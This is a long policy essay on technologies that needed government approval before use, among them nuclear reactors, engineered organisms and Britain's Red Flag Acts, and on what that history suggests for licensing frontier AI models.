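# Technologies that needed government approval before deployment, and the lessons for frontier AI

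## Licences, bans and the other ways to control a technology

Under prior approval, the law forbids a product or activity until a public authority approves it. Governments use it for new medicines, airliners, nuclear reactors and rocket launches. The approval is a licence, which usually comes with conditions and which the authority can suspend or revoke.

Some people want artificial intelligence to be licensed too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, proposed this to the US Senate in 2023. That year, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley drew up a framework under which companies would need a licence to deploy "sophisticated general-purpose" models, meaning to put them to real use.

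Licences go by many names, including permit, authorisation and certificate. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines them by how they work. A statute forbids an activity, an agency has discretion to lift the prohibition for a particular party, and a court can review the agency's decision. This form of control falls between exempting an activity, so that nobody needs permission, and banning it outright.

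A government worried about a new technology can require approval before deployment, use gentler tools, or ban the technology. These options differ in who must act first, who must prove what, and what happens if the government does nothing.

| Instrument | Who has to act first | Who bears the burden of proof | If no official or court acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | An injured person, by suing | The injured person | The product stays on sale |
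| Mandatory disclosure | The company, by publishing facts | Nobody has to prove safety | The product stays on sale |
| Registration | The company, by filing its details | Nobody has to prove safety | Sale may begin once the details are on file |
| Notification rule | The company, by informing the authority | The authority, if it wants to stop the company | The company goes ahead |
| Certification to a published standard | Whoever writes the standard, then the company | The company, on the points in the standard | Sale waits for the certificate, if the law makes one compulsory |
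| Prior approval | The company, by applying | The company | No sale, unless the law treats silence as consent |
| Outright ban | The lawmaker | Those who want the ban, and once it exists those who want it repealed | The ban stands |

### One product under seven rules

Suppose a company invents a powder that clears toxic algae from drinking-water reservoirs. It has tested the powder for a month and found nothing wrong. Nobody knows that drinking the treated water for a year will damage people's kidneys, though a year-long animal study would reveal it.

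With liability alone, the company starts selling the powder as soon as it is ready, and towns get clear water at once. Some years later, a group of kidney patients sue and have to show that the powder harmed them, rather than age or diabetes. If they win, the court can award damages or order the company to stop. The prospect of such a case may have made the company more careful from the start, but only to the extent that it expected someone to trace the harm and expected to have the money to pay. The usual justification for requiring permits in advance, according to the legal scholar Jason Scott Johnston, is that some harm is irreversible or beyond compensation. Johnston also relays the scholar Richard Epstein's complaint that permit requirements give officials "absolute power to issue or deny permits" and so invert the distribution of power in the legal system.

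A mandatory disclosure rule requires the company to publish what the powder contains and what its tests found. The company can comply truthfully and still report nothing about effects on the kidneys, because nobody has tested for them. Disclosure spreads existing knowledge, and it produces new knowledge only if the rule also requires the company to run a study. With that requirement, the rule may act as a different kind of control, since Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty can be so expensive to meet that it works as a licence or a ban.

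Registration means that a company enters its name and product in an official database. No one evaluates the product, but the government learns that it exists and who makes it, which saves time if people fall ill. The public easily mistakes registration for approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, asks firms to register their facilities and list their devices, and warns that neither step means it has approved the facility or the device. Some firms still issued "registration certificates", and the FDA asked them to stop. American pesticide "registration", however, is really prior approval, as Guha and colleagues note, because officials weigh a pesticide's costs and benefits before they accept it.

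Under a notification rule, a company must tell the authority what it is about to do but does not have to wait for consent. If a company gives notice that it will put a powder into reservoirs, an official who has time and suspects a problem might read the file and order a halt, but the powder will go in unchecked if the official is busy with four hundred other files. A waiting period between notice and action would make a proper review more likely.

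Certification checks a product against a published standard. A standard for water-treatment chemicals, for example, might limit impurities and require a 90-day toxicity test. A chemical could pass when the company or an independent laboratory checks it and still make people ill, because all the judgement went into writing the standard. Certification therefore suits known hazards. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be assessed against standards before deployment.

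Under prior approval, an examiner must review a product before the company can sell it. A toxicologist at the authority reads the month of results and asks for a year of animal data, because people drink water all their lives. The longer study reveals the kidney damage. The authority refuses the application, or licenses the powder for ornamental lakes only, and nobody falls ill. If the toxicologist had accepted the shorter tests, the authority would have made a false approval, which means allowing a product that turns out to be harmful. If the powder had been safe, asking for more data would have led to a false refusal, which means blocking or delaying a product that would have done more good than harm. Towns would have lived with toxic algae for an extra year while the company paid for a study that found nothing.

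An outright ban prohibits a use regardless of any evidence an applicant could supply. If parliament has forbidden all algae-killing chemicals in drinking water, then even with ten years of flawless data, the company could only ask parliament to change the law. A ban needs no examiners, but it keeps out safe chemicals along with harmful ones.

Prior approval can be heavy or light. The heavy form is what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit, where the agency studies one applicant's plans and writes terms for that applicant. The light form is a general permit, where the agency studies a whole class of activity once and lets anyone in the class proceed, sometimes after a simple notice, unless it finds reason to withdraw the permission. Biber and Ruhl favour general permits where each act can do little harm, because the paperwork of case-by-case review would outweigh its benefits. A specific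 permit may suit an act that could do great harm, such as adding an unfamiliar powder to a city's water supply.

Actual laws mix these instruments. REACH, the European Union's regulation on chemicals, begins with a demanding form of registration. The *REACH Refit position paper* (2019) from EEB, a federation of environmental campaign groups, praises its principle of "no data, no market", which puts the burden of proving safety on companies. *Action 3* (2025) from Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, describes two further procedures for very hazardous substances. Authorities can ban a substance's use and let companies apply for authorisation to continue, which is prior approval, or they can restrict the substance directly, up to and including a ban.

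### Tests tied to a veto

Prior approval doesn't always require tests. A town council, for example, can grant or refuse a market stall without any experiment. Regulators of medicines do require them, under a system that Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. They define it as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The toxicologist who demanded a year of animal data, and refused the powder because of the results, was practising approval regulation.

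Approval regulation requires the power both to order experiments and to refuse approval. The FDA does not use it for everything it oversees. In a 2024 draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter observes that the agency inspects food but mostly does not decide in advance which foods may go on sale. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of certain large models to report test results, but release did not depend on the government's assessment of those results.

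Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's power to block sales and its power to dictate testing strengthen each other. A firm accepts the regulator's testing rules because it cannot sell without acceptable results. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm tests more. A firm that plans to release more products also has reason to stay on good terms with the people who will judge them.

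Post-approval control covers the duties and powers that apply once a product is on sale, such as incident reports, recalls and suspension. For drugs, it often includes further studies that companies promise the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of these commitments for the new drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85, or 31 per cent. Some of the studies may have needed more than five years, but a company that is already selling its drug also has less reason to hurry than one that is waiting to start.

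### What a licence can cover

An authority that wants to control the algae powder could license the powder itself, the factory that makes it, the water company that uses it, the technician who measures the dose, or the treatment of a particular reservoir on a particular day. Each of these licences would address a different failure. Examining the powder would reveal the kidney damage it causes, while examining the technician would help guard against someone carelessly adding ten times the dose.

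American aviation law covers most of these targets. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* authorizes the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to issue type certificates for aircraft designs, airworthiness certificates for aircraft, operating certificates for airlines and airports, and certificates for pilots, who must be qualified and physically able to do the job. Medicines regulators mainly license the product, while nuclear regulators mainly license the facility, giving permission to build and run a particular reactor.

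Rocket launches are the standard example of a licence for a single act, but the example is dated. Under an older American rule, *Types of launch licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a "launch-specific" licence identified each launch it authorised by name or mission, and ended when the last one was complete. The newer rule, *Part 450—Launch and Reentry License Requirements* in the eCFR (the code's online edition), lets one licence cover any number of launches with the same vehicle or family of vehicles, which makes it more like an airline's operating certificate. Export licences still often cover one transaction.

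Proposals for AI cover nearly every target on this list. Guha and colleagues found plans to license the model, the people who build it, the company, and the data centre that houses the model (Microsoft's idea).

### Development and deployment

Development is all the work that comes before a technology goes into real use. An authority can require approval during development, at deployment, or both. With the algae powder, it could require an application before the company treats its first outdoor test pond, or only before the first sale to a town.

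American drug law requires a company to apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug, but the two stages treat a missed deadline differently. A trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, no one may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect, and the applicant must file full reports on whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The government has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the applicant a hearing. If it misses that deadline, the drug stays off the market, so an overworked agency delays sales but does not prevent trials from starting.

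For AI, the choice of stage depends on how companies make and release the systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers train it in large data centres by running huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing such models, put the cost of training the most capable ones at over a hundred million dollars. Developers then test the model with sets of questions and tasks, and have people deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The results are not conclusive, because later training or a connection to other software can add abilities that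 the testers never saw.

External deployment is release to outsiders. Usually the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers reach the model through an app or a paid connection, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer can instead publish the weights, creating an open-weights model that anyone can copy and run, and no one can recall the copies. Internal deployment is use inside the developer, for instance by its own programmers, and can begin long before release or without one. *Certified Safe* stresses that the weights amount to a single computer file, and that anyone who obtains it is practically as well placed as if they had trained the model themselves.

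The main argument for requiring approval at the development stage is that a model is a file, which a thief could steal and run straight away. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize and use a drug that has failed its trials. Guha and colleagues found two further reasons in the proposals they reviewed: a model can spread from a small trial release, and a developer may never intend a wide release, in which case a requirement for approval at release would never apply. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring approval before training and again before deployment, and lists unsanctioned internal use among the ways a company might evade the rule.

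In a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Koonin objects that people who speak of "regulating AI" make controlling its development sound as feasible as controlling its use, when the two are separate projects. AI is developed in dozens of countries, from published knowledge and with computing power that is for sale. The point about computing power is weaker for frontier models than for small ones. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to notice an unreported training run, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022.

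## The claim that regulation always trails technology

Many writers on law and technology doubt that governments can act before a technology is in use. The legal scholar Gary Marchant is among the best-known proponents of the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law governing it. He argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down, so old rules become obsolete and some new technologies have no oversight at all.

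Larry Downes, who writes about technology and business, turned the idea into a "law of disruption". A 2011 blog post, *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption*, quotes it from one of his books: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

Margan goes further in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article on the American Academy of Actuaries website. He writes that innovations always come before rules, and that it would be "an oxymoron" for a regulator to write rules for something nobody has invented yet. But the article also lists "preventive regulation", in which officials assess a hazard and set controls before it does harm, among the established methods. Both statements can be true, because a rule can come after an invention but before anyone uses the invention. A rule for a whole class of products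 can even come before the invention. American drug law, for example, already requires approval for drugs that no chemist has made.

The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield argues instead that law can keep up. He writes that law is often far ahead of technology, and that lawyers and judges may have to wait years for a technology to mature before they regulate it, which would make some of the lag deliberate.

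### Three claims in one

"Regulation always trails technology" could mean that no law governs a technology before people first use it. A single binding rule in force before a technology's first real use would refute this. Nuclear reactors and engineered organisms are possible counterexamples.

The claim could instead mean that no law arrives until a technology has done serious harm. A technology is a counterexample if a rule aimed at its danger was in force before the first serious injury, even if the rule came years after the technology was first used.

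The claim could also mean that the content of a law always falls out of date, whenever the law is passed. A counterexample would be a law whose main requirements still worked after the technology had changed a great deal, or one that officials updated before the mismatch did much damage. This version of the claim takes longer to check, because a rule may fit well for years before it becomes outdated.

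Because of the word "always", one counterexample is enough to refute any of the three claims. Testing them with "usually" instead would require counting cases.

Good evidence supports the claim about content. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts required them to follow the law as written, and Congress did not relax the rule for pesticide residues until 1996.

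Rules for AI can become outdated much faster. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, cites a projection that the price of 10²⁶ calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill would have let an agency revise the number of calculations from 2027 but not lower the cost threshold, so increasingly powerful models would have fallen below it.

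In the July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht finds the same problem in the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters began with rules for particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models at the last minute. Developers then began to get better results by having models use more compute while answering, which made thresholds based on training compute a less reliable guide to what a model could do.

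None of this shows that the law came late. An early law can still go out of date, and may be more likely to than a later one, because its drafters have seen less of the technology.

### The argument for a lag

People who think regulation must lag behind technology start from the premise that legislators don't understand new technology. Margan points out that evidence about a product's risks appears only once many people use it, and that many inventions fail, so early rules might be wasted effort, and they might also stifle something useful. These are good reasons to be cautious about regulating early, but officials who don't understand a product may still understand its dangers. They can measure the fumes from a new kind of engine without knowing how the engine works.

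Legislators also tend to wait for a disaster or a scandal. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meatpacking plants in Chicago. Congress took three attempts to regulate steamboats. According to Lindsey, the first Act, in 1838, was a vague response to proven dangers, an 1852 Act was more specific, and Congress did not create a central body with national authority until 1871. These histories describe a tendency, which can have exceptions.

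Making law is slow. An agency can spend months or years on a draft before the public sees it, and must then work through the public's comments. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how such procedures accumulate until agencies avoid making or updating rules at all, which lawyers call ossification. Courts are slow too. In 2001 an American appeals court, judging Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier, remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

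Slow law-making leaves a technology unregulated only if companies may go ahead until a rule appears. Under prior approval they have to wait, as one of Downes's own examples shows in the 2015 essay *Fewer, Faster, Smarter*. Amazon asked the Federal Aviation Administration for permission to test delivery drones and received it almost a year later, by which time the approved drone was obsolete. The agency was slow, but the law requiring its approval existed before the drones did. Downes's complaint is therefore about the harm caused by delayed approval, which is a form of false refusal.

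The last premise is that companies can move abroad. Amazon told Congress that it was already testing newer drones in other countries. *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg's survey of attempts to steer technology, describes something similar with embryonic stem cells. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that harmed human embryos. Private money kept the field going, and some American states paid for research so that it would not move overseas. A rule about sales is harder to escape, because a company that develops its product abroad still needs permission to sell it at home. The exception is a product that is easy to move across borders. Sandberg notes that American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s, partly because code is so easy to move.

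Together, these premises make a late law likely when legislators start with no relevant statute and the product is legal by default. They give much less reason to expect one in a country that already requires approval for products of that kind.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if legislators could act as fast as they liked, they would still have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that there is no good moment. A new technology is easy to control because few people depend on it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to choose the right controls. The harms become clear once the technology is widely used, but by then it is hard to control because companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it as it is.

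Margan gives an example of the second half of the dilemma. Some companies enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile and grow as fast as they can, so that their customers will defend them when officials try to intervene. People call this "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber.

The dilemma is a more serious problem for prior approval than slow law-making is, because regulators must decide when they know least about the technology. Compulsory trials provide some of the missing knowledge, but they cannot reveal effects that appear only when millions of people change their habits.

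Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, accepts that people can lose the power to control a technology's risks as they learn more about them, but denies that this makes control impossible. Parson compares knowledge and power across various risks and finds that power did not always fall as knowledge grew.

Most of the successes Parson lists involve new technologies with familiar dangers. A new industrial process still uses energy, gives off fumes and leaves waste, and chemists know what many of those substances do. Even then, control often came late. As Parson puts it, "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and cleaned them up afterwards. That worked because the damage was gradual enough for regulators to catch up, but it would not work for sudden or irreversible harm.

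Authorities had poor knowledge of the risks of nuclear power and aviation but strong control over both technologies. Engineers cannot calculate every way a rare accident could happen in a complex system, but they can add several layers of backup. Competent organisations run the reactors and airliners, there are few reactor sites, and aircraft designs are highly standardised. Hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Authorities could therefore demand more precaution than they might have with perfect knowledge, and accept the extra expense.

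Parson's third group of successes is dangerous scientific research, including early gene-splicing experiments. Governments fund much of this work and can attach conditions to the money, and the researchers form a small community. Parson admits this is the weakest evidence. Nothing terrible happened, but that may have been luck, and the risk assessments may have been little more than a ritual.

Control has worked less well where scientists discovered a new kind of harm. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when researchers found in the 1970s that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. Control is also difficult where the danger depends on how people use a product, as when drivers use smartphones. Parson's last group consists of technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this group,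 along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

For these harder cases, Parson proposes that governments take speculative but disciplined accounts of possible harm seriously before anyone can prove them. Parson wants governments to be willing to impose some controls early, even on research, and to let officials tighten or loosen them as they learn more. Technical bodies would have more say over which activities the rules cover. Parson acknowledges that shifting power from elected legislators to experts in this way raises problems of accountability and of how companies could appeal.

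### What counts as one technology

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objects to the idea that law and technology are in a race. She argues that law governs what people do, so "technology" is the wrong unit of analysis, and that old law usually applies to conduct involving new tools. For example, a driver who runs someone over in a new kind of car can be liable under existing law.

Dickinson argues against new legislation on similar grounds, saying that the general law of injury, contract, property and crime already covers new inventions: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." Dickinson also argues that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have marvelled at a technology, then feared it, then passed laws against it, and that those laws have tended to protect established firms and lock in early designs. If Dickinson is right, the common mistake is to legislate too soon rather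 than too late.

The objection refutes the idea that new technologies arrive in a world without law, but it does less to show that the existing law is adequate. Most of the general law that Dickinson praises applies only after someone has been injured, so it would have come too late for the kidney patients in the algae powder example.

Whether regulation trails technology can also depend on what counts as one technology. The law came thousands of years late if medicines are a single technology, but if each new drug counts separately, American law has been in place first for decades. Anyone testing the pacing problem has to choose a definition before looking up the dates.

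### A test with four dates

Four dates are enough to check the claims about first use and first harm:

- **Feasibility:** when someone first built a working version, or experts knew how to.
- **Law:** when the first binding rule that restricted the technology took effect, whether or not its authors had that technology in mind. General duties, such as the duty not to injure people, do not count.
- **First use:** when someone first put the technology to real use, outside a laboratory or trial.
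- **First recognised harm:** when people first connected a serious injury or loss with the technology.

A law passed before a technology's first use disproves the claim that law never comes first, and one passed before the first recognised harm disproves the claim that law always waits for victims. The technology must also have been feasible when the law was passed, because a ban on something nobody can build sacrifices nothing and proves little. The dates do not show whether the law's content became outdated, which can be judged only by comparing the rules with the technology as it developed.

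Britain's Locomotive Acts, often called the Red Flag Acts, are a good test case. The 1865 Act tightened an 1861 law and limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag.

According to Lindsey, Parliament had real dangers in mind. Steam traction engines weighed up to 14 tons. One member described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide, and the home secretary, Sir George Grey, mentioned fatal accidents. Carriage operators and railway companies also lobbied for limits on a competitor. A few members objected. One of them, a Mr Ayrton, thought ten miles an hour would be better than two in London because slow engines would block traffic.

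The Act covered any road vehicle that ran on "Steam or any other than Animal Power", so it applied to petrol cars before they existed.

| | Steam road vehicles in Britain | Petrol cars in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1801, Richard Trevithick's steam carriage | Mid-1880s, the German cars of Benz and Daimler |
| Law | 1861, tightened in 1865 | 1865 |
| First use | By 1831, when steam carriages carried paying passengers | About 1895 |
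| First recognised harm | 1834, a fatal accident near Paisley | 1896, the death of a pedestrian in London |

The law came thirty years after steam vehicles were first used and well after the first deaths, as the pacing problem predicts. The same law later applied to petrol cars, which nobody could build until some twenty years after it passed, and it suited them badly. A one-ton car had to travel at walking pace behind an escort on foot because Parliament had been thinking of engines many times its weight. Lindsey argues that legislators in 1865 could have foreseen better brakes and lights, but that even experts could not easily have foreseen such small engines.

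Critics were mocking the rules by the 1870s, but Parliament had written the speed limits into the statute and could change them only by passing another. It did so in 1896, when it dropped the escort requirement for cars and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. An official with the power to set terms for each kind of vehicle might have acted sooner, although the carriage and railway companies could have lobbied that official too.

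Commentators have long blamed the Acts for Britain losing its early lead in motoring to France, Germany and the United States. Lindsey reports this opinion but does not try to prove it. Slow, costly driving must have discouraged buyers, but it is unknown how much of the lead Britain would have kept without the Acts.

### Technologies that never arrived

Any count of cases is subject to selection bias. People who think about technology and law tend to think of technologies that exist, such as cars, the internet and social media. A technology that a government stopped early has no users or industry, and few historians study it. If early restraint sometimes works, the usual list of examples will omit its successes and make law look slower and weaker than it is.

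In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas gives nearly twenty examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered never produced a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's design for a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas suspects that there are many more examples, because some decisions left no public record and because people later assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

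One objection is that many of these projects were abandoned because they were expensive, impractical or unwanted. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain it at least as well. Maas concedes that the reasons are often hard to separate.

Many of the cases on the list also involved no actual law. Political infighting delayed some of the weapons programmes. In England, inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Such cases show that technology can be stopped, which is Maas's main point, but they provide little evidence about whether legislators can pass a law in time.

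Sandberg is more sceptical in a survey that sorts bans by how well they worked. Sandberg thinks bans on human reproductive cloning have held simply because very few people want it. There is scant evidence for the Ottoman Empire's supposed ban on printing, a famous example. Sandberg also concludes that no ban has been completely effective. That matters far more for a weapon that could end civilisation than for a medicine or an aircraft, where a rule that most companies obey prevents most of the harm.

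One way to answer the economic objection is to count only technologies that somebody had a strong reason to pursue. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects such cases and separately lists those in which concern for other people, or an ethical objection, outweighed the incentive. The second list includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, with an estimated forgone value of one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. An estimate that large and that distant is very uncertain, but it is right to count only these technologies, because an early ban is good evidence against the pacing problem only if someone was able to use the technology and wanted to. Blinding laser weapons, which governments banned in 1995 when production seemed imminent, look like a more promising case than cloning.

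## Approval required before first use: reactors, engineered organisms and mitochondrial donation

Some technologies needed government approval from their first use. Before any American company had built a nuclear reactor, the law already required a licence to run one. American scientists needed official consent to release genetically engineered organisms outdoors. In Britain, a regulator had to approve each patient for mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses part of a second woman's egg to prevent an inherited disease.

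| | Private nuclear power (US) | Engineered organisms outside the laboratory (US) | Mitochondrial donation (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1942, the first controlled chain reaction; 1951, the first electricity from a reactor | 1973, the first bacteria with spliced genes | 2010, the first human embryos made by the method |
| Law | 1946, a state monopoly; 1954, licences for companies | 1976, a ban on outdoor release by researchers with federal grants | 1990, a bar on altering embryos; 2015, licences for the treatment |
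| First use | 1957 | 1982 for a medicine made by engineered bacteria; 1986 for an outdoor planting | After 2017, with births by 2023 |
| First recognised harm | 1961, three deaths at an Army power reactor | 1999, a death in a gene therapy trial | None so far |

### Nuclear power

The US government built its first reactors during the Second World War as part of the atomic bomb project. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress kept the technology in government hands and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. The result, which Walker and Wellock (2010) call "a virtual Government monopoly" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, amounted to an outright ban for private companies.

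Congress lifted the ban eight years later with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies build and run reactors if the AEC licensed them. Congress acted mainly for prestige. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. The first privately owned plant to supply the public grid, General Electric's small Vallecitos reactor in California, started up in 1957.

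The 1954 Act divided licensing into two steps. A company first sent the AEC a safety analysis of its proposed reactor. If the AEC accepted the analysis, it issued a construction permit. When the plant was complete, the AEC checked that it met the safety requirements and issued an operating licence, which the company needed before it could load fuel. The AEC judged each application separately because designs varied too much for universal standards. Its staff reviewed the site, the specifications and the safety features, and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did its own review before the AEC's commissioners decided.

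To start building, a company had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. It could resolve the remaining safety questions during construction, and there were many. Engineers did not know how well metals would last under stress in a reactor, or exactly how water would react with uranium. The chairman of the expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

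That judgement soon came under pressure. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The panel found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, and inserted the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily have issued a permit at that stage, but feared that waiting would delay "a very important program".

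Walker and Wellock trace the decision to the AEC's conflicting duties, since the 1954 Act required the agency both to promote nuclear power and to protect people from its dangers. Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel a statutory body and requiring that its reports on licence applications be published and that a public hearing be held on every reactor. Trade unions challenged the Detroit permit in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In 1966, after the reactor had received its operating licence, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. Congress split the AEC in the 1970s and gave its regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

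This history refutes the claim that no law governs a technology before its first use, although the Detroit permit shows that such a law can be weak. It counts less against the claim that laws are passed only after serious harm. No American had died in a power reactor accident by 1954, but atomic bombs had killed huge numbers of people in 1945, and doctors had linked radiation to cancer and sterility decades earlier. If all nuclear technology counts as one technology, serious harm did come before the law.

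Under the two-step system, a company could spend years building a plant and then face a second decision about whether it could run. In 1989 the NRC approved an alternative, Part 52, which allows a company to get a combined construction permit and operating licence. The company must still meet specified conditions before it starts the reactor. It can also seek approval for a site or a standard design in advance. The NRC issued its first combined licences in 2012, for reactors in Georgia and South Carolina. Companies can still use the two-step route.

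Congress and the White House have since tried to make the NRC decide faster, because they blame slow licensing for the shortage of new reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 sets a 25-month deadline for decisions on some combined licences, mainly for established designs at existing nuclear sites. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the NRC to set an 18-month limit for a final decision on any application to build and operate a reactor, counting from the first required step. It also gives the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations.

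In March 2026 officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the expected date for the main overhaul of reactor licensing had moved to February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes the 18-month limit on final decisions as already in force, but the NRC has left binding deadlines for those decisions to "a future rulemaking". For now, the NRC's target is for its staff to complete the final safety evaluation, which comes before the decision, within 18 months of accepting an application for review.

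In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule meant to complete most contested hearings in about a year, partly by starting them before the staff finish their technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Two weeks later it announced that the expert panel would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The same panel had objected to the Detroit reactor, which would presumably have counted as novel.

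TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and the NRC (2026) authorised a construction permit two years later, its first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. The staff's technical review took less than 18 months. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, the decision came five months ahead of the original schedule but three months after a shorter target the NRC had set itself. TerraPower still needs a separate operating licence.

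If the NRC misses one of these deadlines, the law still bars anyone from building or running the reactor. To discourage delay, the order puts financial pressure on the agency. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, but new caps limit what it can collect, so the agency rather than the applicant bears the cost of a slow review.

### Engineered organisms

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California showed how to splice foreign genes into bacteria, which copied the genes as they multiplied. Other biologists saw a danger because the usual host was *E. coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut, and some researchers wanted to give it genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals.

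In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, and researchers appear to have respected it. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the methods they had.

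The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this plan into detailed Guidelines in June 1976. The Guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited several types of experiment, including any deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. They bound grant recipients, and a university that broke them could lose its funding. Companies followed them voluntarily, except in places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, which made them compulsory for everyone in 1977. Around that time, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research but passed none. In *The Legal and Regulatory Context for Human Gene Editing*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, the legal scholar Alta Charo counts Asilomar as a success partly because it "forestalled what might have been really onerous government action".

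The first product on sale was human insulin made by engineered bacteria, which the FDA approved in 1982. It required no new law, because insulin was a drug and new drugs already needed approval.

Releasing engineered organisms outdoors was harder. Steven Lindow at the University of California had altered a common bacterium by removing a gene that helps frost form on leaves, and he hoped that spraying it on crops would protect them. By then the NIH had relaxed its ban to allow exceptions, and in 1983 it approved a small trial on potatoes. Campaigners led by Jeremy Rifkin sued. A federal judge halted the trial in 1984 because the NIH had not properly examined the environmental risks, which a 1970 statute required it to do, and an appeals court agreed.

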